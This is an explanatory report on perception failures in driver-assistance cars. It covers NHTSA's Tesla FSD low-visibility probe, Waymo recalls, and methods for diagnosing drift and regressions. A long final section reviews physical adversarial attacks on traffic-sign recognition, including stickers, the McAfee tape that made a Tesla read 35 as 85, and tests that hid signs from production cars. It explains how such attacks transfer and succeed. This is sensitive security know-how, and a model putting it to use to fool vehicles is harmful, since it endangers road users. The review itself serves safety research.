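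On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't prove that the earlier tests were inadequate, since a company can learn from a crash what it could not reasonably have known before.

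NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024, after identifying four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then, the count had grown to nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury, and the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

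NHTSA has also narrowed its description of the problem. In 2024, it was investigating whether the system's controls reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It now defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect that the cameras are degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. A car that detects objects very well could still have this defect if it gave no warning when detection failed.

NHTSA has reached some preliminary findings, but it has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect.

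| Subject | What NHTSA has found so far | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both | How often this happens on drives that don't end in a crash |
| Detecting other vehicles | In further crashes that came to light in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | Whether the vehicles were visible in the raw camera images |
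| The update | Tesla's own analysis is that it may have affected three of the nine crashes | When Tesla released it, which cars have it, and whether it would have prevented any of the three |
| Validation | Tesla uses "regressions" as a measure of performance in internal documents | How Tesla tested poor visibility before and after it dropped radar, and with what results |

The finding about late warnings suggests that Tesla should have tested how early alerts appeared. At 65 mph, a car needs 87 metres to stop on a dry road, and without braking it covers that distance in about three seconds. If an alert appears two seconds before the car reaches a stationary vehicle, the driver can't stop in time. A test that recorded only whether an alert appeared would count this as a success.

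Changes to the alert also need testing with drivers. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's July letter. The agency has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring a chime that sounded too often, but a validation record should include that reason.

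An investigator can answer only part of the decision sequence from the evidence so far. Glare, fog and dust are hard to place outside the operational design domain, since Tesla promoted FSD as working wherever it was available and NHTSA calls such conditions relatively common. Tesla also can't easily claim that they were unforeseeable, because it built a system to detect them. But the public record does not establish whether that system passed its tests, failed them and went on sale anyway, or was never tested realistically. NHTSA's July evidence list includes the number of fog, glare and dust cases in the test sets, which would help settle this.

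It is also unclear how much the removal of radar contributed. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but the agency's letter doesn't describe the document's contents. The Ford cars in the earlier NTSB investigation had both radar and cameras and still did not brake for stationary vehicles. To find out whether radar would have helped here, engineers could drive towards a target in glare and dust with both sensors and compare the distances at which each detects it.

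NHTSA notes that Tesla claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. The agency also quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". If the photon-counting claim is right, Tesla should be able to support it with detection distances measured in glare, which NHTSA has requested.

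Tesla also states, in a footnote on its website, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. By that reasoning, the driver should have taken over before each crash. The argument is a serious one when the system is Level 2, since drivers can notice fog or sun glare themselves. But they can't tell how well the cameras are detecting the road, and may assume the cameras are working as long as the car drives smoothly. NHTSA believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD couldn't handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for intervening.

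Tesla argues more broadly that cars using FSD crash less often. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) cites the company's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions for cars using FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These figures are averages over all conditions. If 1% of FSD's miles were in glare, fog or dust, and it crashed ten times as often per mile there, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than without the problem. FSD could therefore be safer than a human driver on average and still have the defect that NHTSA alleges.

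Tesla did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked about the upgraded investigation in March, according to Transport Topics. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep some material confidential, including low-visibility data from photon counting and details of its testing and validation, arguing that publication would help competitors. Companies often make such requests, but if NHTSA grants this one in full, outsiders may learn the agency's conclusion without being able to check the tests behind it.

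NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September, rather than the July letter's August deadline, to answer a question about changes to reduce false braking, because Tesla needed more time to find studies of whether those changes worked. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as under way. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

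## Testing whether something changed after release

A detector may pass a well-designed test, work well for months and then start to fail. In most cars the network's weights stay fixed between updates, so investigators look for a change in the car's sensors, map or software, in the scenes it encounters, or in the meaning of what its cameras record.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe these changes in terms of the input *X*, such as a camera image, and its correct label *Y*, such as "cyclist".

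In an input shift, also called covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same. For example, a commuter's car records far more dark images in December than in June. A scratched lens also shifts the inputs, even if the street hasn't changed.

In a label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the members of each class look the same as before. Suppose a detector misses 10% of e-scooter riders and 2% of everyone else. If a rental scheme raises scooter riders from 1% to 11% of the people a car encounters, the overall miss rate rises from 2.08% to 2.88%, even though the miss rate for each group is unchanged. Terminology varies, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a change in the distribution of labels a "semantic shift".

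In a concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. In September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on most streets with street lighting from 30 mph to 20 mph. A lit street with no speed sign looked the same afterwards, but software that inferred a 30 mph limit from the lamp posts would now be wrong.

### Drift, or a gap that was always there

The 2025 paper's examples of input shift include a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. Both are distribution shifts, but neither is necessarily drift. A network trained without night scenes may fail on its first night in service, before anything has changed.

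To tell the two apart, engineers ask whether the release version would have failed on release-day data. They find recordings from around the release date that contain the same condition, and run the version that the manufacturer released through them. They then run that version and the current one on recent recordings:

| Release version, old recordings | Release version, recent recordings | Current version, recent recordings | Likely explanation |
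|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | An update caused a regression |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | The scenes, the sensors or the correct answers changed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The weakness was there at release |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Something changed, and an update has since dealt with it |

Something may still have changed in cases that fit the third row. For example, the detector may always have missed cyclists with a certain very bright front light, and those lights may have gone from rare to common. Failures would then have risen after release even though the weakness was already there.

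Old recordings are useful for comparison only if they include the conditions in which the failure occurred. For example, the release version's good results on last summer's recordings don't show that it could handle snow. To check whether a map change contributed to the failure, engineers can rerun the same recording on the same software with the map from the release date.

### Finding the version where a regression began

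If the table suggests that an update caused the failure, engineers replay one recording through different versions to find the first that fails. They can start with the middle version and halve the range after each replay. If any of 64 versions could have been the first to fail, six replays will identify it.

Repeatedly halving the range of versions to find where a failure began assumes that the failure persisted once it appeared. If version 20 introduced it, version 30 fixed it and version 50 reintroduced it, the search will find only one of the two starting points. If the failure is intermittent, engineers need to run each tested version many times, because a chance pass can send the search into the wrong half. Once they have found the first failing version, they apply its changes one at a time, because a single release may contain a new network, a new threshold and a new fusion rule.

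A single recording can't show how widespread a regression is, so engineers run both versions on a large set of labelled recordings and count the negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right.

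Suppose the old version reads 9,800 of 10,000 signs correctly and the new one reads 9,850. The net gain of 50 could come from correcting 150 old errors and introducing 100 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1%. If most of those 100 errors are on signs partly covered by snow, the new version will read signs less reliably in a cold city.

Some flips come only from the randomness of training. Engineers can measure how many by retraining the old version and counting the flips between the two copies. In the 2026 study of language models, no single signal reliably predicted which answers would regress. This may not carry over to road-sign readers, but it is a reason to rerun the recordings instead of trusting the new version's confidence scores.

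### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo recall shows how engineers trace a regression, although the fault was in prediction, not perception. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features were already present when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

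The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The case against the August release is convincing mainly because Waymo identified a mechanism in the software. Timing alone would have been weak evidence. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, soon after the summer holidays, so the cars were meeting far more school buses than in July whatever software they had. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week when it opened its investigation, and a growing fleet will record more violations even if each car drives as well as before. Engineers can correct for both effects by dividing the number of violations by the number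 of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

That mechanism doesn't explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. That period starts before the August release, but without a date for each violation, it's unclear whether any happened before the release. Violations in Austin continued after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every car had it. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

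At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). On the bus's camera, this violation would look much like those in September. An investigator who grouped them all together might conclude that the fix had failed, or that the August release was never to blame.

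### When and where the errors rose

Before replaying any recorded data, engineers can narrow down the cause of a rise in errors by checking which cars it affects and how quickly it began.

| Pattern | First thing to suspect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each car gets worse on the day it installs an update | Software | Replay old recordings through both versions |
| Every car gets worse at one place from one date | The road or the map | Compare the map with the site and with earlier footage |
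| One car gets worse suddenly | A repair, a knock or a failed sensor | Check its service record and measure its camera angles |
| One car gets worse gradually | A dirty, scratched or ageing sensor | Clean or replace the sensor and drive the same road |
| Cars across a region get worse gradually | Season, traffic or new kinds of vehicle | Compare with the same month last year |

A software fault can look gradual if the manufacturer installs an update on a few cars at a time. The fleet's error rate then climbs over several weeks, even though each car's rate jumped when it got the update. Plotting each car's errors by time before and after installation makes the jump visible.

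Small counts also rise and fall by chance. If a fleet averages four misread signs a month, it has about a 5% chance of recording eight or more in a given month, and a 47% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

Engineers can check the sensors' calibration by comparing where the camera and the lidar place the same lamp post. If the gap grows over several months, one of the sensors has probably moved. They should also check whether confidence scores are as reliable as they were at release. If 80% of detections scored around 0.8 were correct in June and only 65% are correct in December, something has changed, even if the average score is the same. The detector may also now pass more false detections to the fusion software, which still handles a score of 0.8 as it did in June.

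### Monitoring the inputs

Checking correctness requires labels, and nobody labels most of what a fleet records. Manufacturers can instead monitor quantities that don't require labels, such as image brightness, the number of detections per mile, or how often the speed limit read by the camera differs from the one on the map.

A more general method is to train a classifier to predict which of two periods a recording came from. If the periods are alike, it will be right about half the time. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, applied this to road tests by the Chinese company DiDi, with the driving software held constant. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when comparing different weeks in one region, and 66.5% when comparing different regions in the same week. Traffic therefore differed much more between regions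 than between weeks.

If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, then 2(*a* − ½) is a lower bound on the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound is about 0.07 for the weeks and 0.33 for the regions. It is more informative than a significance test. In Lu and colleagues' artificial data, a small local difference and a large general one both had a p-value of 0.012, the lowest the test could produce. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the small difference and 64.9% for the large one. With 20,000 test cases, even 51% accuracy is distinguishable from guessing, so the operator of a large fleet will find a statistically significant shift almost every week.

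The researchers also looked for the kinds of scene that had changed and found more U-turns because of new test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. These findings are more useful than a general alert that December differs from June, because an investigator can check each one.

Automatic alerts produce many false alarms. If a system checks 200 statistics a day and each has a 1% chance of triggering an alert when nothing has changed, it will raise two false alarms a day on average. Engineers can wait to investigate a shift until it has lasted several days or appeared in several cars, but they will then react later to real problems.

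Even a real shift may be harmless. When trees lose their leaves, a camera's images change a great deal, but a detector may find cars just as well. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance. Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A new type of sign might appear in one frame in 10,000 and barely alter the statistics, yet the car could misread it every time. Wales's new speed limit would not have altered the images, so input monitoring could not have detected it. An alert is a reason to label a sample of recent recordings and measure the error rate, which is the only way to find out whether perception got worse.

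*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that earlier monitors work only with particular network designs, need examples of the shift in advance, or depend on image generators that need a lot of computation. It proposes using large general-purpose vision networks instead. These help an investigator because the monitor doesn't rely on the features of the detector under suspicion.

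### Dividing up a fall in accuracy

Several things often change together, and engineers want to know how much each contributed. Suppose a sign reader's accuracy falls from 98% in June to 94% in December, with no update in between:

| | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Signs passed by day | 80% | 50% |
| Signs passed at night | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy by day | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy at night | 94% | 89% |
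| Overall accuracy | 98% | 94% |

The car now passes more signs at night, when its accuracy has always been lower, and its night readings have also become less accurate. Engineers can estimate the effect of the new mix of day and night signs by changing the mix first and keeping June's night accuracy. Overall accuracy would then be 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 94 = 96.5%, so the mix accounts for 1.5 points of the drop and the worse night readings for the other 2.5. If they instead change the night accuracy first and keep June's mix, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 89 = 97%, so the worse night readings account for 1 point and the mix for 3.

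Both orders are valid. The new mix alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, and the worse night readings alone would have lowered it by 1 point. The remaining 1.5 points came from the two changes together, because the extra night signs were also read less accurately.

Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. It averages each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Here the mix accounts for (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25 points and the worse night readings account for (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. The shares always add up to the total, and a change that improves accuracy has a share with the opposite sign.

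The Shapley value is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict how much a repair will raise accuracy, which is what an engineer choosing a repair needs to know. Restoring night accuracy to 94% would raise December's overall accuracy from 94% to 96.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, while the Shapley value is 1.75 points.

Ten possible changes can combine in 1,024 ways, and the car has operated under only two of those combinations, June's and December's. Zhang and colleagues estimate the rest by reweighting recorded cases. To imitate December's mix with June's recordings, engineers would count each night sign 2.5 times and each day sign 0.625 times. This requires overlap between the conditions in the recordings and those being imitated. If it never snowed in June, reweighting June's recordings cannot show how the car would have performed in snow.

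The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show that the correct attribution for the same fall in performance can depend on the direction of cause. For road signs the direction is fairly clear, because the type of sign determines what the camera records. If a car moves to roads where 80 signs are more common, engineers should attribute the effect to the change in class frequencies. If they reversed the arrow in the graph, they could attribute part of the effect to a change in the link between image and label, and look for signs with new meanings.

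*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), takes another approach, called DISDE. Instead of averaging over orders, it compares performance on the conditions that both periods share:

1. Train a classifier to tell June's cases from December's. Cases that it can't place confidently are the shared ones.
2. Reweight both months' cases so that the shared ones count most. In this example the shared mix is about 68% day and 32% night.
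3. Measure how far accuracy falls between June's own mix and the shared mix. This is the effect of more frequent hard cases, about 0.6 points.
4. Keep the shared mix and switch from June's results to December's. This isolates worse performance in the same conditions, about 1.6 points.
5. Measure how far accuracy falls between the shared mix and December's own mix. This is the effect of conditions that were rare or absent in June, about 1.8 points.

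Adding the third and fifth steps gives about 2.4 points for the mix, close to the Shapley figure of 2.25. The split depends on how engineers define "shared". Another definition that Cai and colleagues allow gives about 2.6 points for the mix and 1.4 for the worse readings. They report that the choice makes little difference to the conclusions in practice.

Both methods can mislead if the categories are too broad. Suppose the sign reader has been right on 96% of signs on dry nights and 86% on wet ones ever since release. If 20% of June's night signs were in rain and 70% of December's were, night accuracy would fall from 94% to 89% even though the reader had not changed. An analysis with only "day" and "night" categories would show a decline in night performance, and engineers might replace a working camera. Adding rain as a category would show that the change in mix explains the whole fall.

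Cai and colleagues show the same kind of problem with employment data. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the drop to a difference between the states in how people's characteristics relate to their employment. They had left education out of the data. When they included it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

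Their satellite-image experiment uses data closer to a car's camera images. They trained one network normally and another with a method that makes the internal features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The second network lost less accuracy to shifts in the features but more to changes in how features relate to labels, and it did no better overall. A repair that stops a drift monitor from raising alarms may therefore leave the errors in place.

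Zhang and colleagues tested their method on hospital data. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care did worse in the southern United States than in the Midwest, where it was trained, and the method attributed 29.5% of the decline to differences in patients' ages. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the decline by 36.6%. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had created much of the age difference themselves by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. Neither team tested its method on vehicles.

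### Evidence from vehicles on the road

Published evidence of drift in vehicle perception is limited. Lu and colleagues used real road tests and kept the software fixed, which is the right design, but they measured uncomfortable driving, not missed objects, and compared weeks instead of seasons or years. They also described each scene by the position, speed and type of the surrounding road users, taken from the cars' logs. If a camera had started to miss cyclists, the logs could have contained fewer cyclists, and the analysis might have mistaken this for a change in traffic.

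Other recent studies simulate drift or use fixed datasets. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, studies shifts due to seasons and weather on BDD100K, the driving dataset used in the skin-tone research. Because the dataset is fixed, it can show that a detector does worse in some conditions, but not that a car's perception got worse after release. *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds drift to its training data, for example by varying the lighting and the placement of signs. It notes that this can't guarantee good performance on real roads, where the drift may differ.

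Recall reports describe real failures but usually lack the data needed to distinguish drift from a weakness already present at release. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into motorway construction zones. In May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise the zones, a tendency to prioritise avoiding other hazards, or both.

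This recall covers production dates from March 2022 to May 2026, whereas the school-bus recall covers software from one release up to the next fix. The longer range suggests a long-standing weakness, though it doesn't prove that every version had it. Of the 13 failures, five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. A few unusual road layouts may have caused them all, in which case they are much weaker evidence of a general decline than 13 unrelated failures would be. Waymo could test whether its software got worse by replaying the April and May recordings through its 2025 version.

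Trends in crash counts are no easier to interpret. Given the labelling problems Tesla described to NHTSA, better labelling alone could make crashes in glare appear to increase.

To measure drift directly, a manufacturer would have to run one fixed software version on newly labelled recordings from the same roads every month for at least a year. It could do this on a workstation while its cars kept receiving updates. Manufacturers have the recordings and the old versions, but none of these studies or recall reports includes results from such a test.

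## How altered traffic signs cause misreadings, and how often they do on production cars

An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, unlike drift, which can affect every car in a region. An adversarial alteration is a physical change to an object, designed to make a model misread it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such alterations work on models in a laboratory. These alterations have worked much less often on production cars (cars the public can buy), and the results vary widely between cars.

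An alteration can make a car misread one sign as another, miss a real sign, or detect a sign that doesn't exist. A car that resists one of these errors may still be vulnerable to another, so an investigator should check which errors a study tested before applying its results to a crash.

### How a small change can alter the reading

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. The images for which "30" and "80" tie form the decision boundary between those classes. A clean photograph of a 30 sign normally lies well within the "30" side. To change the reading, an attacker has to push the image across the boundary, but the change can look small to a person.

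A small change to an image can make a network misread a sign because thousands of tiny effects add up. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network gives a clean sign a raw score of 6 for "30" and 2 for "80", and a barely visible change to any one number shifts the gap between the scores by 0.002. If all 3,072 changes favour "80", the gap shifts by about 6.1, so "80" leads by 2.1 and the network classifies the sign as "80" with about 90% confidence. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel out and the gap typically shifts by only 0.1. Real networks respond less evenly, but the example shows why a designed pattern can cause a misreading where random specks of equal strength would not.

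Attackers increase the network's error with the same kind of calculation used in training, but they adjust the image instead of the network's weights.

That calculation requires access to the network, which manufacturers keep secret. An attacker would normally have to design the alteration on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that an alteration that fools one model also fools another. Transfer is possible because networks trained on similar images often learn to use similar patterns, but it is unreliable. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues initially expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on a car whose software they couldn't inspect (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019).

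### Why a real sign is harder to alter than an image

Someone editing an image file can change every pixel by an exact amount, but someone altering a real sign can't change the background and has to use one pattern for the car's whole approach. According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), that pattern must still work despite changes in distance, angle, light and weather, dirt on the camera or the sign, and a printer's inaccurate colours. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) points out that physical alterations therefore usually have to be much larger than digital ones.

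Distance alone makes it much harder for an altered sign to fool a car. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a strip of tape five centimetres wide is about eight pixels wide at 10 metres and fewer than two at 50 metres. A pattern that relies on fine detail may therefore work only when the car is close. The car also captures many frames as it approaches and may combine them, so fooling it in a single frame is often not enough.

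### Early tests, from stickers to a strip of tape

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, the classifier misread it the same way in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. It read the unaltered sign correctly throughout, so the stickers caused the misreadings.

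The experiment showed that stickers can mislead a network under varied conditions, but it is weak evidence about cars. The researchers built the classifier and used full knowledge of it to design the stickers. It recognised only 17 types of American sign. They filmed with a phone at no more than 20 mph and cropped every image by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images read as a 45 mph limit fell to 70% on average, although the classifier still failed to read "stop" in 90%. Some misreadings were by small margins. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

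A car has to find a sign before reading it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, cites several works that found altered signs were not yet a threat to object detectors, which are more common in cars than plain classifiers. By then, Eykholt and colleagues had reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tested printed, altered speed-limit signs on a track in Israel. They drove an unnamed production car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different light and lane positions, and recorded the output of its sign reader. The reader misread about 40% of the altered signs, and it misread those on almost every lap.

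That figure is not the chance that an altered sign will fool a car. The researchers started with about 1,500 designs, kept around 100 that did very well against a second classifier in the laboratory, and chose the final signs from those by hand. They also counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, which happened with some signs for reasons they couldn't determine. They counted it as a failure when the car didn't react to a sign at all, though someone studying hidden signs would have counted that as a success. The consistency between laps is the most useful finding for an investigator, because it suggests that a failure caused by an altered sign may be easy to reproduce if the sign survives.

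The security company McAfee reported the best-known case on 19 February 2020 (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Bloomberg). Its researchers used their own classifier to design four stickers and put them on a 35 mph sign, which the camera in a 2016 Tesla read as 85. They then removed stickers one by one to see when the effect would stop. The car still read 85 when the only alteration was a piece of black tape, about two inches long, across the middle of the 3.

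McAfee tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera system that used the EyeQ3 chip. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. This seemed to happen only when the driver first engaged cruise control, so a Tesla already cruising at 35 mph would not have sped up by itself.

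The final tape was much simpler than the stickers, and people can see how it makes a 3 look more like an 8. An ordinary scrap of tape in the same place would presumably have had the same effect. The camera's weakness was therefore partly ordinary trouble reading damaged digits, as in the taped-sign case. Very few American roads have an 85 mph limit, so the system could have rejected the reading by checking it against a map.

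McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Neither announced plans to fix existing cars, but Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. McAfee couldn't fool the latest version in a 2020 car, though it describes that testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, and McAfee noted that the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed signs at all. The result therefore applies to one generation of hardware and may not apply to later Teslas.

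### Four production cars and 30 combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, carried out the broadest of these tests on production cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, out of a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

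The researchers tested only alterations that hide a sign. They chose three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests, including one from Eykholt's team, and applied each method to two different detectors, which gave six alterations per sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations to test. The researchers did three drives for each combination and checked whether the car displayed the sign when it should have.

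The alteration hid the sign in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and had no effect in any run for the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models.

| Car | Sign | Does the car remember a sign it can no longer see? | Alterations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
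| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successes involved the same car and the same type of sign. The 6.67% average therefore greatly understates the risk for C2's stop-sign reader, on which a third of the alterations worked every time, and overstates it for the other four pairs of car and sign type.

The results in the original papers were also a poor guide to the results on the cars. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had fooled an unidentified commercial vehicle with it. The method from Eykholt's team had a published rate of only 18.9%, yet one of its two stop-sign alterations fooled C2 in every run. The researchers recreated all three methods because nobody had published the code. Two of their versions did about as well as the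 originals and the third did better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the low success rate on the cars.

The study has important limits. The researchers drove only on sunny afternoons and only at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where they put up the signs. They also did not test whether an alteration could make a car misread one sign as another, the error McAfee had produced.

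Three runs is also a small sample. An alteration that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results, because every combination either always worked or always failed and each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign. Their argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the conditions they tested. They could not make many more runs outdoors without the light changing.

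The researchers' estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of American sales of cars with sign recognition is too high. It counts all 2023 sales by five brands, but they tested only four cars, one from each of four brands. Models of the same brand may have different cameras and software.

The signs stood on a car-park roof, where no map would have listed them, so the cars could not have looked up the correct sign instead of reading the altered one. On a public road, a map might provide extra protection.

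### Why it is harder to hide a sign than to invent one

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present on every run, but C1 did not. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an undetected object within about three seconds, so the three cars must have had a separate memory for signs, which they cleared only after passing the sign's position.

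An alteration hides a sign from such a car only if it works the whole time the car could detect the sign, because the car stores a sign after one correct detection. For the same reason, a fake sign has to be detected only once to succeed.

Suppose an alteration succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* moments, and the moments are independent. It hides the sign throughout the approach with probability *p*ⁿ. It invents a sign at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten moments, the results are:

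| Success at each moment | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of inventing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost zero | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The assumption of independence exaggerates the difference. Images taken a metre apart are very similar, so an alteration that causes a misreading at 20 metres will probably cause one at 19 too. If the results were perfectly correlated, an alteration that works on 90% of images would hide or invent a sign on 90% of approaches. In practice, its chance of hiding a sign would probably be between 35% and 90%.

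The number of moments falls as the car's speed rises. Wang and colleagues calculate it as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs to memorise the sign. With a distance of 30 metres and a memorising time of one second, the shortest display time in their test, a car travelling at 5 mph has about 13 chances to detect the sign. An alteration that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on only 25% of approaches. At 30 mph the car has about two chances, and the same alteration would hide the sign on 81% of approaches. The low test speed may therefore have made the cars look harder to fool than they would be on the road.

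To see how much memory matters, the researchers applied these formulas to detectors whose results they could measure at each distance. They averaged over normal road speeds and various memorising times:

| Hiding method | Average success, ignoring memory | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Method from Eykholt's team | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Second method | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Third method | 47.5% | 5.2% |

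These figures are for alterations designed with full access to the detector. The method from Eykholt's team worked almost every time from 20 to 30 metres away but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres, so a car that remembers the signs it has detected would usually register the sign just before reaching it. The average success rate of the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6% when the researchers tried them on detectors other than those used for the design. By the same calculation, fake signs made with the second method succeeded 64.2% of the time on other detectors. The researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars, so their success on those cars remains a prediction.

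Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why so few alterations worked on the cars. Memory can't be the only reason, because all six alterations failed on C1, which lacks it, and both successes were on C2, which has it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much as memory.

Memory has a different effect when an alteration makes a car misread one sign as another. The outcome then depends on whether the car keeps its first reading, made farthest from the sign, or its last, made nearest to it. Nobody has established which reading the four cars keep. The three that read speed limits displayed a new limit only after passing the sign, whereas the car in the taped-sign case began to accelerate 18 metres before it.

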